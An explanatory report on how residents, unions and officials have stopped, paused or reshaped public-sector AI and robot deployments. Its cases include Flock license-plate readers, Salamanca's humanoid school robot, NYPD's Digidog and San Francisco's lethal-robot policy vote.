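# How community opposition has stopped or reshaped public-sector AI deployments

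## How public bodies buy AI and where residents can stop them

Public-sector AI deployment is the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system or robot by a government body such as a school district, police force, city or welfare agency. Examples include cameras that read license plates, software that forecasts where crime will occur, and programs that rank benefit claimants by how likely they are to be cheating. Since the early 2010s, residents in several countries have organized against such systems. The opponents include people subject to the systems, such as parents, students and benefit recipients, and groups that speak for them, such as local unions and campaign groups. Officials have cancelled some systems, suspended others and kept many under tighter rules.

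Most of these systems come from private companies, and public bodies obtain them through procurement, the process of choosing, approving and paying for a vendor's product. Residents have most leverage when somebody in that process has to make a decision, so it helps to know when those decisions come and who makes them. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities about this process. Five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves, and all seven bought it under the same long-standing rules that apply to pencils and school buses. The sample leans towards large cities, and the staff who felt behind were mainly in the smaller ones.

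### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a police department wants automated license plate readers (ALPRs), cameras with image-recognition software that record passing vehicles' plates, with the time and location, in a searchable database. The idea may well have come from a salesperson. Johnson and colleagues found that vendors did much to teach city staff what AI was good for, through demonstrations that resembled sales pitches. They also found that some vendors left out basic facts unless staff asked.

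Residents seldom hear about this stage. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) observed in *Automating Public Services* that governments mostly do not tell the public where and how they use automated systems. The main remedy is a public records request, a demand under a freedom of information law for documents such as emails, price quotes and draft contracts. Agencies can refuse or stall, which may lead to a lawsuit. Records can be even harder to get when a private intermediary is involved. In Atlanta, a charity called the Atlanta Police Foundation makes purchases on behalf of the police. Local journalists and researchers sued the foundation and won a ruling that public records law covers some of what it does, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

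Next the vendor may offer a pilot, a trial period that is often free. Denver's 111 Flock Safety cameras went up in 2024 as an eight-month pilot, according to GovTech's *Denver Mayor Extends City’s Use of Flock License Plate Readers*. EFF points out that in many places a trial does not trigger the rules that would require anyone outside the police department to consider a purchase. Residents may have no meeting at which to object, which leaves them with petitions and letters. After a pilot, residents who want the cameras removed also have to argue against a tool already in daily use. By October 2025, Denver officials were crediting the cameras with 352 arrests and 250 recovered vehicles.

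If a city pays for a system from its own budget, residents can speak at the budget hearings. If a grant pays for it, the elected body may vote only on whether to accept the money, and opponents have to notice that vote in time. In Kalamazoo, Michigan, the city commission approved a $490,000 federal grant for patrol vehicles on November 16, 2026. Two commissioners then called a special meeting, and a week later the commission accepted the grant with added safeguards, as Public Media Network's *Kalamazoo City Commission Accepts $490,000 Patrol Vehicle Grant With Added Safeguards* (2026) describes. Patrol vehicles are not AI, but a grant for cameras can go through the same procedure. Grants can also make a system look cheaper than it is. In Sumner, Washington, according to EFF, a $50,000 grant covered the first year of a Flock system; after that, the city owed roughly $39,000 a year.

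For a large purchase, the city usually issues a request for proposals, a document that sets out what it wants and invites competing offers. In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, ten employees scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on several criteria and invited the top three to give a demonstration. Residents had no seat on that panel, though the criteria matter to them. When the City of Boulder, Colorado, sought bids for its license plate reader contract in 2026, it required bidders to follow its data-sharing principles. The city kept its existing Flock cameras on in the meantime.

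The winning vendor and the city then sign a contract, usually before the city has had full access to the system. Several employees told Johnson and colleagues that they regretted terms they had agreed to before any harm surfaced. One city found that its contract included at most five phone calls for support.

Some cities require the elected council to vote on every contract, while others require no vote. At council meetings, general public comment gives each speaker a few minutes on matters outside the evening's hearings, while a public hearing is a separate slot for a particular decision. The City of Littleton's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) is a typical example, with a three-minute limit. Councils can also approve contracts on a consent agenda, a group of supposedly routine items passed in one voice vote. In Louisville, Colorado, the mayor or any council member can remove an item from the consent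 agenda for separate action, so a resident who spots a surveillance contract on it needs to persuade only one of them.

Elections also put pressure on the same people, but more slowly. The Georgia branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the 2025 candidates for Atlanta City Council whether they would require public oversight before police could acquire surveillance technology, and published their answers.

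Once the system is running, residents can complain or sue. Where a higher regulator exists, complaining to it is cheaper than suing. In the European Union, for instance, people can complain about the use of their personal data to a national data protection authority, which can order a public body to stop using the data. A court can do more, but a lawsuit usually needs a claimant whom the system has harmed, and it may take years. Evidence is hard to get in either case. Johnson and colleagues found that vendors often supplied no performance figures after launch, and that one city had to devise its own measures for a gunshot detection system.

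When a contract comes up for renewal, city officials can end it without proving wrongdoing or breaking the contract. New Bedford, Massachusetts, gave Flock, its license-plate reader vendor, written notice of non-renewal on October 8, 2026, five weeks before the contract expired (Bianchi, 2026, *New Bedford confirms it won’t renew Flock license-plate reader contract*). In Columbia, Missouri, dozens of residents spoke against Flock at a public hearing that November, and the council voted 5 to 2 not to renew (Matos, 2026, *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*).

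It also matters which officials have the power to act. In August 2026, the city council in Lansing, Michigan, asked the mayor's administration to stop using its Flock cameras. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Lansing City Council to consider ban on existing Flock cameras* that by late October the administration had done nothing and the council was considering an outright ban.

### Why many systems never face a vote

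That is the textbook purchase, but Johnson and colleagues concluded that most AI reaches cities by other routes. One reason is that cities let staff buy without asking the council when the price is below a set threshold, on the theory that expensive purchases are the risky ones. Under the rules of the City of Colorado Springs (2024), a contract between $150,000 and $499,999.99 goes from the department head to a deputy chief of staff, and more expensive contracts need more senior approval. Price is a better guide to risk for road salt than for software, because a cheap software subscription can collect data on everyone who drives through town.

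In Denver, a spending threshold let the mayor's office keep its Flock cameras without the council's approval. After a public backlash, the office asked the council to reject a $666,000 extension of the Flock contract, and the council did so unanimously in May 2025. The office then left the cameras up and signed a new contract for just under $500,000, the level at which the council must approve. In October it added five months at no charge, again without going to the council. Residents packed a town hall to protest, as Axios' *Public outrage grows against Johnston over Flock contract renewal* (2025) describes. In 2026, The Denver Gazette reported, the mayor's office indicated that the next contract would need the council's approval.

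In September 2026, Kalamazoo's city commission began requiring public review of certain surveillance contracts at any price, according to Public Media Network's *Kalamazoo City Commission Adopts New Public Review Requirement for Surveillance Technology* (2026). Until then, staff could approve contracts of up to $100,000 on their own. The commission adopted the rule 5 to 2, and the two dissenters said they did not really know how the public felt about the systems. McNeill (2026), in *Next Flock contract renewal to be up to Kalamazoo city commission vote*, mentions an allegation that staff had bargained the Flock price below $50,000 to avoid a vote. The allegation is unproven and does not fit well with the $100,000 limit. The city had just renewed its Flock contract, so the first vote under the new rule may be a year away.

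Federal grants leave a wider gap in oversight. The law professor Crump (2016), in *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement*, traced how Seattle's police acquired a surveillance drone in 2010. The council had authorized the police chief to accept about $3.6 million in anti-terrorism money to train first responders. The police spent about $82,500 of it on the drone, which the authorization did not mention. Council members learned of the purchase from the press in 2012, after EFF had sued the federal aviation regulator for records of drone flights. "We didn't even know we owned drones," one of them recalled. Public anger led the mayor to end the program. Crump saw little threat in the drone itself, which was loud, weighed a little over two pounds and flew for about ten minutes. She thought the secrecy increased opposition and may have ended a useful program.

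AI can also come in under existing contracts. A city may "piggyback" on a contract another government negotiated, often without reopening the terms, or a vendor may add AI features to software the city already uses. Some employees told Johnson and colleagues that vendors had refused to let them opt out. Bundling makes a single product harder to contest, because people who object only to that product have to oppose the whole package. In November 2026, for example, Walker, Michigan, approved a contract with the police technology company Axon that covers both an upgraded records system and plate readers to replace its Flock cameras (Landstra, 2026, *Walker approves contract with Axon, set to replace Flock cameras*).

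Even a vote may involve very little scrutiny. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Oakland's council spent two minutes on a center that would link the city's surveillance systems. Once residents found out, they packed council meetings, and the city cut most of the project after millions in federal money had gone into it.

### Surveillance oversight ordinances

Some cities have tried to close these gaps with surveillance oversight ordinances, which require public notice and a vote by an elected body before police or city agencies acquire surveillance technology. Seattle passed the first in 2013, in response to the drone and a network of cameras. Santa Clara County, California, passed a fuller version in 2016, which EFF considers the first of the current type. By the ACLU of Georgia's count, 26 jurisdictions with nearly 18 million people now have one.

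The ACLU's *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024) is a model text that cities can adapt. Under it, a department must seek the council's approval before it applies for a grant, accepts a donation, borrows equipment or signs an agreement, so it can no longer avoid a vote through a low price or a free trial. The department must first publish an impact report, which explains how the technology works, what it costs and what harm it might do to civil rights, and a use policy, which sets out what staff may do with the data and how long they may keep it. Both must be online for at least 21 days before a public hearing. The council may approve the proposal only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the proposal safeguards civil rights.

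Systems already in use go through the same process, and the department must stop using any that the council has not approved within 180 days of the department's submission. Each year the department reports on use, data sharing, complaints and cost, and the council decides whether the technology still meets the standard. Anyone can sue over a violation, and a plaintiff who wins recovers legal fees. Exemptions are a weak point, and EFF warns that a loosely written emergency clause could cover so many cases that the rule rarely applies.

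Local surveillance rules vary. San Diego's ordinance adds a Privacy Advisory Board and requires staff to hold meetings in the neighborhoods where a technology would go (Wray, 2022, *San Diego’s surveillance tech ordinance receives approval*). Grand Rapids, Michigan, took a narrower step in August 2026 by placing its police license plate readers under an existing surveillance policy, so any renewal or expansion needs the city commission's approval (Wheaton, 2026, *Grand Rapids announces new oversight rules for police license plate reader cameras*).

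Part of the effect is deterrence. Restore the Fourth's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances* cites Somerville, Massachusetts, where police withdrew requests for plate readers and another surveillance product after the council pushed back on their impact reports. Restore the Fourth campaigns for these laws, so it has an incentive to pick favorable examples. But Johnson and colleagues, who had no such stake, noticed that employees in cities without privacy or surveillance policies spoke considerably more positively about AI policing tools, which is consistent with deterrence.

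The model text binds only city departments. It doesn't cover state welfare agencies, national ministries, or school districts that are legally separate from the city. Residents who object to those bodies' systems have to rely on courts, regulators, elections and any public meetings the bodies hold.

### Outcomes and errors

A system counts as *stopped* if officials cancelled it, banned it, declined to renew it or never switched it on, as in Columbia. It is *paused* if they suspended it without a final decision, and *reshaped* if it went ahead under new limits, such as narrower uses, required approvals or shorter data retention. A pause can become a stop, as in Renton, Washington, which paused and covered its 24 Flock cameras. In November 2026 the contract ended and the cameras were due to come down (KIRO 7, *City of Renton ends Flock camera contract*, 2026). Oklahoma City's system was reshaped.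 The council renewed its contract with Flock in August 2026 despite widespread opposition but imposed new oversight on the company (Smothers, *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras*, 2026). Walker is harder to classify because Flock's cameras are going but plate reading will continue with another vendor.

Whether reshaping a deployment counts as success depends on what its opponents wanted. *From access and transparency to refusal* (James, Hynes and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes people who want to see how a government's algorithms work from people who reject them altogether. Denver's mayor secured a $100,000 penalty for each time Flock shares the city's data with federal agencies, but Councilwoman Sarah Parady still held that the company "has no place in our city".

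Many of these disputes are about false positives, such as honest claimants whom software marks as likely frauds. Even a small error rate can produce many of them. In a hypothetical town that pays benefits to 1,000 people, 20 are cheating. The town's software catches 18 of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 980 honest claimants, which is 49 people. Investigators receive 67 names, and almost three in four of those people are innocent. The vendor's claim that the software clears 95 percent of honest claimants would be true, and so would a campaign group's claim that most of the people it flags did nothing wrong. If only two people in the town were cheating, the same software would still flag about 50 honest ones.

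### The choice of cases

In each case below, a public body deployed or planned the system, identifiable local people opposed it, and the outcome is well documented. Selecting cases this way favors fights that made the news. Crump chose her cities because information about them was plentiful, and she warned that such a selection cannot support causal conclusions. Redden and colleagues looked for cancelled systems by asking experts and searching published material, and they did not claim that their list was complete. Campaigns that failed quietly and systems that agencies dropped without telling anyone are probably missing. The cases can therefore show how opposition has worked, but not how often it succeeds.

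Some of these systems are simple. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Arkansas home care algorithm applied fixed rules written by people, without machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data. Johnson and colleagues gave their interviewees a definition of AI broad enough to include both: any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Someone concerned mainly with the special risks of machine learning could fairly call that too broad, but the disputes are similar for both kinds of system. A claimant with a wrongful debt notice cannot tell whether a neural network or simple arithmetic produced it. Either way, the agency has the same power to cut a payment or demand money back, and the claimant has the same trouble finding out how it reached its decision and getting a mistake corrected.

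## The humanoid robot in Salamanca's schools

In June 2026 the school board of Salamanca, a small city in western New York, voted to buy a humanoid robot for its high school. The district attached the contract to the board's public agenda, but Sierra Abrams, a local parent, found out about the purchase from a district Facebook post. By the time parents and the state teachers' union objected, the board had approved the money and the manufacturer was building the robot. The district put the project on hold on July 24, before the robot reached a classroom.

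Salamanca is the only incorporated US city entirely within a Native American reservation. Its school district has about 1,300 students, of whom 32 percent identify as American Indian or Alaska Native and 79 percent are economically disadvantaged, according to the New York Focus article that broke the story, *Rural NY School District Will Be One of First to Bring Humanoid* (Manno, 2026). Both supporters and opponents of the robot program used these facts. State Senator George Borrello, who represents the area, told Manno that the program could bring tutoring to students whose families cannot pay for it. Zakiyah Shaakir-Ansari, who helps run a statewide advocacy group, objected in the Alliance for Quality Education's *AQE Responds to Plans for Humanoid Robot at Salamanca High School* (2026) that underserved students were once again "guinea pigs" for untested technology.

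The deal began when a former colleague of Superintendent Mark Beehler met an investor at a dinner and they talked about bringing Realbotix robots into schools. The Associated Press reported in Education Week that Beehler thought the company was a natural fit because its robots already came with Woz Ed, a technology curriculum from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak that the district teaches. The robot and its software cost $57,590, which Realbotix's chief executive, Andrew Kiguel, called a discount. The list price for the robot alone started at $95,000. A San Diego charter school had paid another manufacturer $500,000 for two robots the year before.

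### How the robot and its avatar would have worked

The district bought two linked products. One was "Sally", a life-sized seated robot with silicone skin and long brown hair. It could move its face, arms and hands, but not its legs. Students at the high school helped design it, according to *Aborted plan for life-like robot in NY classroom alarms state teachers union* (Gould, 2026). The other was Realbotix's Optio, an AI teacher's assistant and home tutor that would show students an avatar of the robot on their laptops.

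A student doing homework could ask the avatar a question or upload a photo of the assignment. The software held the district's curriculum, and its designers intended it to guide the student towards an answer without giving it. It could also translate into more than 100 languages and produce a lesson on a topic the student chose. In class the next day, the student would give the robot an identification code ("I'm student number 1234", in Kiguel's example), and the robot could continue the earlier conversation. A teacher who lost their place in a lesson could ask it what came next.

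Some words, such as references to suicide or self-harm, would trigger an alert to school administrators. In a demonstration for Manno, Kiguel typed that another student was bullying him and that he wanted revenge. The avatar advised him to go to a trusted adult and tell a parent.

The district planned to start with one classroom in August and open the software only to teachers, juniors and seniors, according to Beehler in WKBW's *Salamanca Superintendent sets the record straight on AI-powered robot* (2026). If the pilot went well, other high school classes would follow. The district would judge the pilot mainly by what students and teachers thought of it. Their opinions could have shown whether they liked Sally, but would have been a poor measure of whether it taught them anything or gave wrong answers.

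The Salamanca City Central School District relied on what it called a closed system to keep the robot safe. In *Preparing Students for Tomorrow While Keeping Learning at the Center*, district officials promised that the robot would use only material the district had loaded, would not search the internet, and would answer "I don't know" to questions outside that material. They also promised that it would collect no personally identifiable information, record no audio or video, and send nothing to Realbotix.

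These promises are hard to reconcile with the product Kiguel described. A robot can resume yesterday's conversation with student 1234 only if the system has kept some record of it, and somebody at the school presumably knows who student 1234 is. Realbotix later said, more carefully, that students would log in through the district's existing systems and that any information linked to them would stay encrypted and under the district's control. Keeping the data from the vendor does protect students, but the system would still collect it. The word "closed" was also ambiguous. Beehler said that all data would stay on a campus server, yet students were supposed to use the avatar at home, so their laptops would have needed some connection to that server. He probably meant that the software took no answers from the internet, but a parent could easily have thought the system was offline.

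### Two weeks in July

The district announced the pilot on July 10, and Manno's article followed on July 14. On July 21 Beehler presented the plan to the school board and repeated his assurances about privacy. The district posted a recording of the meeting on Facebook, and residents argued in the comments. On July 23 the union, New York State United Teachers (NYSUT), issued a statement against the robot.

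The next day the state education commissioner, Betty Rosa, wrote to Beehler that she was still concerned about the effect of a humanoid robot in a high school classroom, even after her staff had met with the district that week. She also pointed out that a presentation to the board had called the robot a "tutoring platform", although district officials had assured her department that it would not deliver instruction. Beehler had told WKBW that "Sally" would act as a sort of after-hours tutor, which made it harder for the district to answer that only the avatar would tutor.

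The district announced the hold hours after Rosa's letter. Officials explained in a statement that they were working through "enhanced student data privacy agreements" with the state education department and wanted to hear more from the community. The Post Journal's *Salamanca pauses use of educational robot* (2026) includes the full statement.

### The objections and the replies

The district's official reason for acting was the privacy objection. In NYSUT's *Letter to Commissioner Betty A. Rosa* (2026), sent just after the hold, union president Melinda Person asked how long the school would keep students' conversations, who could read them, and whether a parent could have them deleted. She also doubted that a code could keep a student anonymous in such a small school. These questions matter because teenagers might well tell a homework tutor things late at night that they would not want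 a teacher to read, and the alerts for self-harm depended on software checking what they wrote.

The objection about screen time was weaker for Sally than for the avatar because Sally is a physical robot that sits in a chair. Beehler acknowledged the concern and said that AI should support human connection. NYSUT had already called in May for limits on students' use of AI, including a ban on companion chatbots for children under 16. Most juniors and seniors are 16 or older, so that ban would have had little effect on this pilot.

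Many critics feared that the robot would replace a teacher. Joplin Ficek, who graduated from the high school in 2024, told the Associated Press that the district should hire more people instead. Beehler replied that no robot could replace a human in a school, and that it would be bad for students even if one could. There is no report of the district planning to cut a job. Person argued that the $57,590 could have paid for a human teaching assistant. However, an assistant needs a salary every year, while the robot's main cost after purchase was a software subscription that Person put at nearly $2,000 a year.

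The manufacturer's connection to sex dolls drew the most attention. In the July 23 statement from NYSUT (2026), Person said a robot from such a company had "no business in our classrooms". Realbotix, formerly a cryptocurrency company called Tokens.com, bought Simulacra, the company behind the sex-doll brand RealDoll, for $16.7 million in 2024. It now has one subsidiary for robots, Realbotix LLC, and another for the adult business, Intima LLC. The company said the subsidiaries had separate staff, premises and product development, and that Sally was a new educational machine with no hardware adapted from a doll.

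Nothing in the public record contradicts that, but the businesses are more closely connected than it suggests. Brownell (2026) reports in *New York school pauses classroom robot pilot with Toronto’s Realbotix* that the company had hoped to use Simulacra's skill with realistic figures and synthetic skin to move into family-friendly robots. The adult business also still brings in most of the revenue. Realbotix (2026) told its investors that Intima earned $746,000 of the parent company's $932,000 in revenue in the nine months to June 2026. The company has promised to separate the two through a stock market listing for Realbotix LLC, but the parent expects to keep a majority of the shares.

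All this raises the question of how carefully the district checked its supplier. It doesn't make the tutor unsafe, and Beehler was right that people use the same technology for very different purposes. But Realbotix had never worked in education. The Salamanca contract was worth almost a third of what Realbotix LLC earned in those nine months, so the company badly needed a showcase, and it called Salamanca its "flagship deployment".

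Person's most serious objection concerned the robot's resemblance to a human. Realbotix is best known for companion robots meant to relieve loneliness, and Kiguel has said that he wants machines "indistinguishable from humans". Person asked what would happen if a student became attached to the robot, and whether any independent child psychologist had reviewed it. She pointed out that privacy agreements could not settle whether such a machine belongs in front of children at all.

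The plan also had local supporters. One Facebook commenter who used AI at work was excited for the district's children and thought AI skills would make them more employable. Beehler said that students in Salamanca usually have to travel one to two hours to see new technology, and that banning AI would not work because students find a way around most rules. The sources don't show which side had more support in the town. Abrams objected partly on environmental grounds, and the district replied that the robot would use about as much electricity as a laptop.

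### What the parents did and what the state did

The timing suggests that Rosa's letter was decisive. After a week of criticism from residents, Beehler defended the plan to the board, and the district was still going ahead. The district stopped within hours of hearing from Rosa, and the first reason it gave was an agreement it had to reach with her department. In the passages that reporters quoted, she voiced concern and promised to monitor the project but did not order a halt. Still, a small district that needs the state's cooperation on student privacy could hardly ignore her.

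Parents mattered earlier, by making the robot a public issue. Rosa wrote in her letter that many parents and teachers were "understandably concerned". But there is little sign of an organized parents' campaign in Salamanca. Reporters quoted a few residents and many Facebook comments, while the organized opposition came from statewide groups based elsewhere. Person credited the outcome to a news story, to parents and educators, and to the commissioner. NYSUT wants a state law, so it has a reason to stress that no existing rule stopped the robot, but Person's account fits the dates. Most likely, the news story and the reaction to it got the state's attention, and the state's intervention then stopped the project. If the commissioner had been less interested, the parents would have had to change the minds of a board that had already voted yes.

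### After the hold

The district does not appear to have made a final decision since July, so the project counts as paused. In *Western New York School District Hits Pause on Robot Teacher Amid Scrutiny*, Manno (2026) quoted Kiguel as saying Realbotix would respect whatever the school decided. In August the company still listed "a deployment in education" among its successes.

The dispute has since moved to the state capital, where the education department is writing guidance on AI in schools and legislators have proposed two bills aimed at humanoid robots. The stricter one, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the education law* (2026), dates from July 31. It would ban humanoid robots from instruction in every school in the state. Courses in subjects such as robotics and AI, which Sally was meant for, would be exempt, but even there a robot could not perform any teaching function,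 including helping students who ask it questions. The bill would also forbid schools to keep a student's conversations with an AI system after a session ends, so Sally could not remember earlier conversations, which was the purpose of the identification codes.

The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A11693* (2026), from September, would require each district to adopt a policy against using humanoid robots to teach or tutor. Its title mentions avatars, but its definitions cover only physical robots. Salamanca could therefore drop Sally and keep the avatar, although the avatar is the part that would be available to students at home. Both bills went to the Assembly's education committee.

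A third bill, which the legislature had passed before the hold, might affect the avatar more. According to Person, it would ban AI companion features for minors, including software that is presented as human or uses what a child said in earlier sessions. It was waiting for the governor's signature in late July and would take effect in January 2027. Person asked whether anyone at the district had checked if Sally would still be legal halfway through its first school year.

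### Lockport, Bend and New York City

New York had already restricted one school technology after a local fight. In January 2020 Lockport, another district in the west of the state, switched on cameras with facial recognition, software that identifies people by comparing their faces with stored images. The system searched for people the district had barred from its schools. Parents opposed it, and the New York Civil Liberties Union sued the state education department on behalf of some of them for approving it. State lawmakers passed a moratorium that year, and in 2023 Rosa banned the technology in schools across the state. This took more than three years, compared with two weeks in Salamanca, but the ban covers every district. Person could cite it against Sally because other Realbotix robots have facial recognition. The company had said it would leave the feature off this one, and she asked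 whether anyone had verified that.

Schools in Bend, Oregon, used a platform from a company called MagicSchool, at $4 per student a year, which included a chatbot named Raina. Promotional videos presented Raina, a rainbow-haired character in a unicorn beanie, as a "new best friend". Parents collected more than a thousand signatures in about three weeks for a petition against heavy use of screens and AI, and they filled a school board meeting on February 10, 2026. By then they had got part of what they wanted without knowing it, because MagicSchool had withdrawn Raina from students on January 28. Baires (2026) discovered the withdrawal while reporting *Bend parents protested an AI chatbot*. The district's technology director had been defending the chatbot to her without knowing that it was gone, although the company had mentioned the change in a newsletter.

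The protest at the meeting cannot have caused the withdrawal, which came 13 days earlier. The petition may have started shortly before the withdrawal, but MagicSchool removed Raina from students everywhere, and there is no evidence that it did so because of Bend. Students in Bend can still use a chatbot with a neutral voice and no character, so the system was reshaped rather than stopped. The case supports Person's worry about attachment, because MagicSchool reached the same view despite its commercial interest in the product. A company spokesperson called the parents' concerns about unhealthy relationships with chatbots "valid" and said they were the reason for removing Raina. The parents also had good reason to doubt the district's vetting, since its technology director did not know which tools students had.

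The role of parents is clearer in New York City. In April 2026 the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, halted plans for an AI-focused high school in Manhattan that was due to open the next school year. He did so amid growing opposition to AI in classrooms and said he understood parents' concerns, according to The Star's *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash* (2026). In June, 29 of the 51 City Council members asked the mayor and Samuels to pause generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, in the city's schools. They complained that the draft rules failed to address the main concerns of parents and education researchers, Bamberger reported in the New York Daily News. In July Samuels froze purchases of educational software until the school system had finished its AI guidance.

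In September the city announced a ban on students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools (*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, Education Week, 2026). Parents probably contributed to the ban, since they had been pressing for limits for months and council members had taken up their complaints. But teachers and researchers were also pressing for limits, and the order of events alone cannot show whose pressure mattered most. The ban left out high schools, so parents who wanted a moratorium in all schools got only part of it.

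Los Angeles went further the same month, with a moratorium for all students. Parents around the country were organizing against AI in schools by then, but that is only weak evidence that parents influenced the Los Angeles decision.

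## Police robots in New York and San Francisco

Unlike Salamanca's robot, which never reached a classroom, New York City's police robot was already going out on calls when the public noticed it. Public anger led the police to give it up in 2021, but a new mayor brought it back in 2023. The dispute in San Francisco was over one sentence in a policy, which would have let police kill people with robots the department had owned for years. The city's elected supervisors approved the sentence in November 2022 and reversed themselves a week later.

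### Digidog's removal and return

The New York Police Department (NYPD) began leasing Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in late 2020. Officers nicknamed it Digidog. They deployed it only a handful of times, including to a hostage-taking in the Bronx and a public housing block in Manhattan, according to Scientific American's *The NYPD's Robot Dog Was a Really Bad Idea* (2021).

Digidog, the NYPD's Spot robot, is about two feet tall and four feet long, weighs roughly 70 pounds, walks at up to 3.5 miles per hour and can climb stairs. Its cameras, some of them thermal, send live video to an officer, who can also talk through the robot to anyone nearby. Its software handles balance and footing but does not decide where to go or whom to watch. *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), the NYPD's current policy, specifies that the officer steers the robot with a handheld controller and stays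 at the scene throughout.

As photos and videos of Digidog spread, some people objected to the expense, others to the threat to civil liberties, and many found the robot creepy. The New York Police Department cancelled the lease, worth roughly $94,000, on April 22, 2021, four months before it was due to expire. The public learned of the cancellation from the department's response to a city council subpoena. CBS News' *NYPD Ends Contract With 'Digidog' Early After Public Backlash* reports that a police official blamed the cancellation on criticism that Digidog stood for militarized policing and the treatment of low-income neighborhoods.

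The police never accepted the criticism. Engadget reported that John Miller, then the deputy commissioner for intelligence and counterterrorism, said of Digidog that people "had improperly used it to fuel arguments about race and surveillance". Council member Ben Kallos had proposed a ban on armed police robots. WBGO (2021) noted that his bill would not have affected Digidog, because Boston Dynamics makes buyers agree not to use Spot as a weapon.

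The NYPD had given up the robot voluntarily, and no law stopped it from getting another. In April 2023 Mayor Eric Adams announced Digidog's return at a press conference in Times Square. "A few loud people were opposed to it and we took a step back," he said of the earlier decision, according to Fox News. "That is not how I operate." The police paid with about $750,000 in forfeited proceeds of crime, so the money did not have to come from the department's budget. The New York Civil Liberties Union called Digidog and two other new devices "policing toys", according to Newsday, but this time city hall did not change its decision.

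### The case for sending a robot

Adams gave the example of an armed person barricaded inside a building. A robot can go in first, locate the person and relay a conversation, and if the person shoots, the robot is hit instead of an officer. The same reasoning applies to a hostage-taker or a suspected bomb. San Francisco's bomb squad can fit a robot with a steel tube that fires a jet of water to break open a suspicious package while the technician stays away from it. Few critics in either city disputed these uses.

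A week after the announcement, a parking garage in Lower Manhattan collapsed and killed a man. A robot dog searched the unstable building, and Adams said that without it the city would have put firefighters at risk. That is a good argument for the technology, but a weaker one for giving it to the police. Amsterdam News (2023) wrote that the robot reportedly had a Dalmatian paint job, which suggests that it belonged to the fire department.

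### New York's rules since 2023

New York's 2020 Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act requires the NYPD to publish a draft policy for each new surveillance technology and take public comments. Nobody outside the department has to approve the policy, so the act is weaker than surveillance oversight ordinances that give a council a vote.

Even so, the NYPD covered Digidog under an existing policy for "situational awareness cameras" instead of writing a new one, reasoning that the robot merely enhanced a technology the public already knew about. The city's inspector general for the police objected in 2022 and 2024, finding that this practice undermined the purpose of the law (City & State, *Inspector general*, 2024). In February 2025, investigators told the council that the robots bought in 2023 had enhanced capabilities that the department should at least have disclosed in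 an addendum (transcript at citymeetings.nyc, 2025).

The council amended the act that year, and in February 2026 the NYPD issued a separate policy for Digidog and two other remote-controlled robots. The policy bans using them for surveillance, routine patrol or crowd control, and prohibits weapons and facial recognition. The police say they do not record the robots' video or sound. These limits address much of what people feared in 2021, but the NYPD wrote them and can change them after another round of comments. It does not appear to have given up the robots since. Opponents in New York stopped Digidog for two years, and its use is now subject to published limits.

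### How a California law raised the question of lethal force

San Francisco's police had 17 robots in 2022, 12 of them working. Most ran on wheels or tracks, and officers drove all of them by remote control. The largest could climb stairs and lift more than 85 pounds, while the smallest were cameras on wheels that an officer could throw into a room. The department acquired most of them between 2010 and 2017, without any public decision on whether police could use them to hurt people.

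The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 481* (AB 481, 2021) forced that decision. It covers 14 categories of what it calls military equipment, including armored vehicles, tear gas, and remotely piloted ground and aerial machines. A police department must write a policy stating what each type is for and when officers may use it, and the local elected body must approve the policy by ordinance at a public meeting. Among other findings, the body must determine that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe. The law covers both existing equipment and new purchases, and departments had until May 1, 2022 to start seeking approval for equipment they already owned, according to the law firm LCW. After approval, the department must report every year on use, complaints and cost, and the elected body decides whether to renew its approval.

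The first draft of San Francisco's policy did not mention lethal force by robots. Supervisor Aaron Peskin, who chaired the committee reviewing it, added a ban: "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person." Police officials crossed it out and wrote instead that robots could be a deadly force option when the risk to life was imminent and outweighed any other option. Mission Local (2022), a neighborhood news site, published the story a week before the full board was to vote.

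That sentence resulted from both AB 481 and Peskin's attempt to write a ban. The law put the draft policy in front of him, and his attempt made the police spell out a power they had until then left unstated. Jennifer Tu of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization that was tracking the law across California, told Mission Local that most departments' policies seemed not to mention robots. San Francisco's might also have passed without mentioning them if Peskin had not tried to write a ban.

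### Two votes in San Francisco

On November 29, 2022, after more than two hours of debate, San Francisco's supervisors approved the policy 8 to 3, even though the city had already banned police use of facial recognition. *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022) describes the conditions the supervisors added. Officers would first have to try other force or de-escalation, or conclude that it would not work, and only a few senior officers could authorize a lethal use.

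San Francisco police wanted to be able to send in a robot with an explosive charge to breach a building or to "incapacitate or disorient" a dangerous person inside, according to SFPD's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). They said they had no plans to put guns on robots, but admitted that an explosive charge could kill. The term "killer robot" was accurate in that sense, but it misleadingly suggested that the robot would make the decision, when an officer would control it throughout.

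The only American precedent was in 2016, when Dallas police used a robot carrying explosives to kill a sniper who had shot dead five officers. San Francisco owned the same model. An assistant chief also cited the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, but the American Friends Service Committee later wrote in the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate* that questioning had shown a lethal robot would not have been safe or effective there.

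Opponents argued that distance makes killing easier. Tu saw a big difference between hurting someone in person and doing it through a screen, and the ACLU warned that an operator who sees less of the scene is more likely to hit the wrong target. Tu's organization also expected racial disparities to get worse, because San Francisco police had killed Black people at 9.7 times the rate of white people between 2013 and 2021. Distance could also make officers less likely to kill, since an officer who is in no danger has less reason to shoot out of fear. With only one case in the country, nobody had the evidence to settle this.

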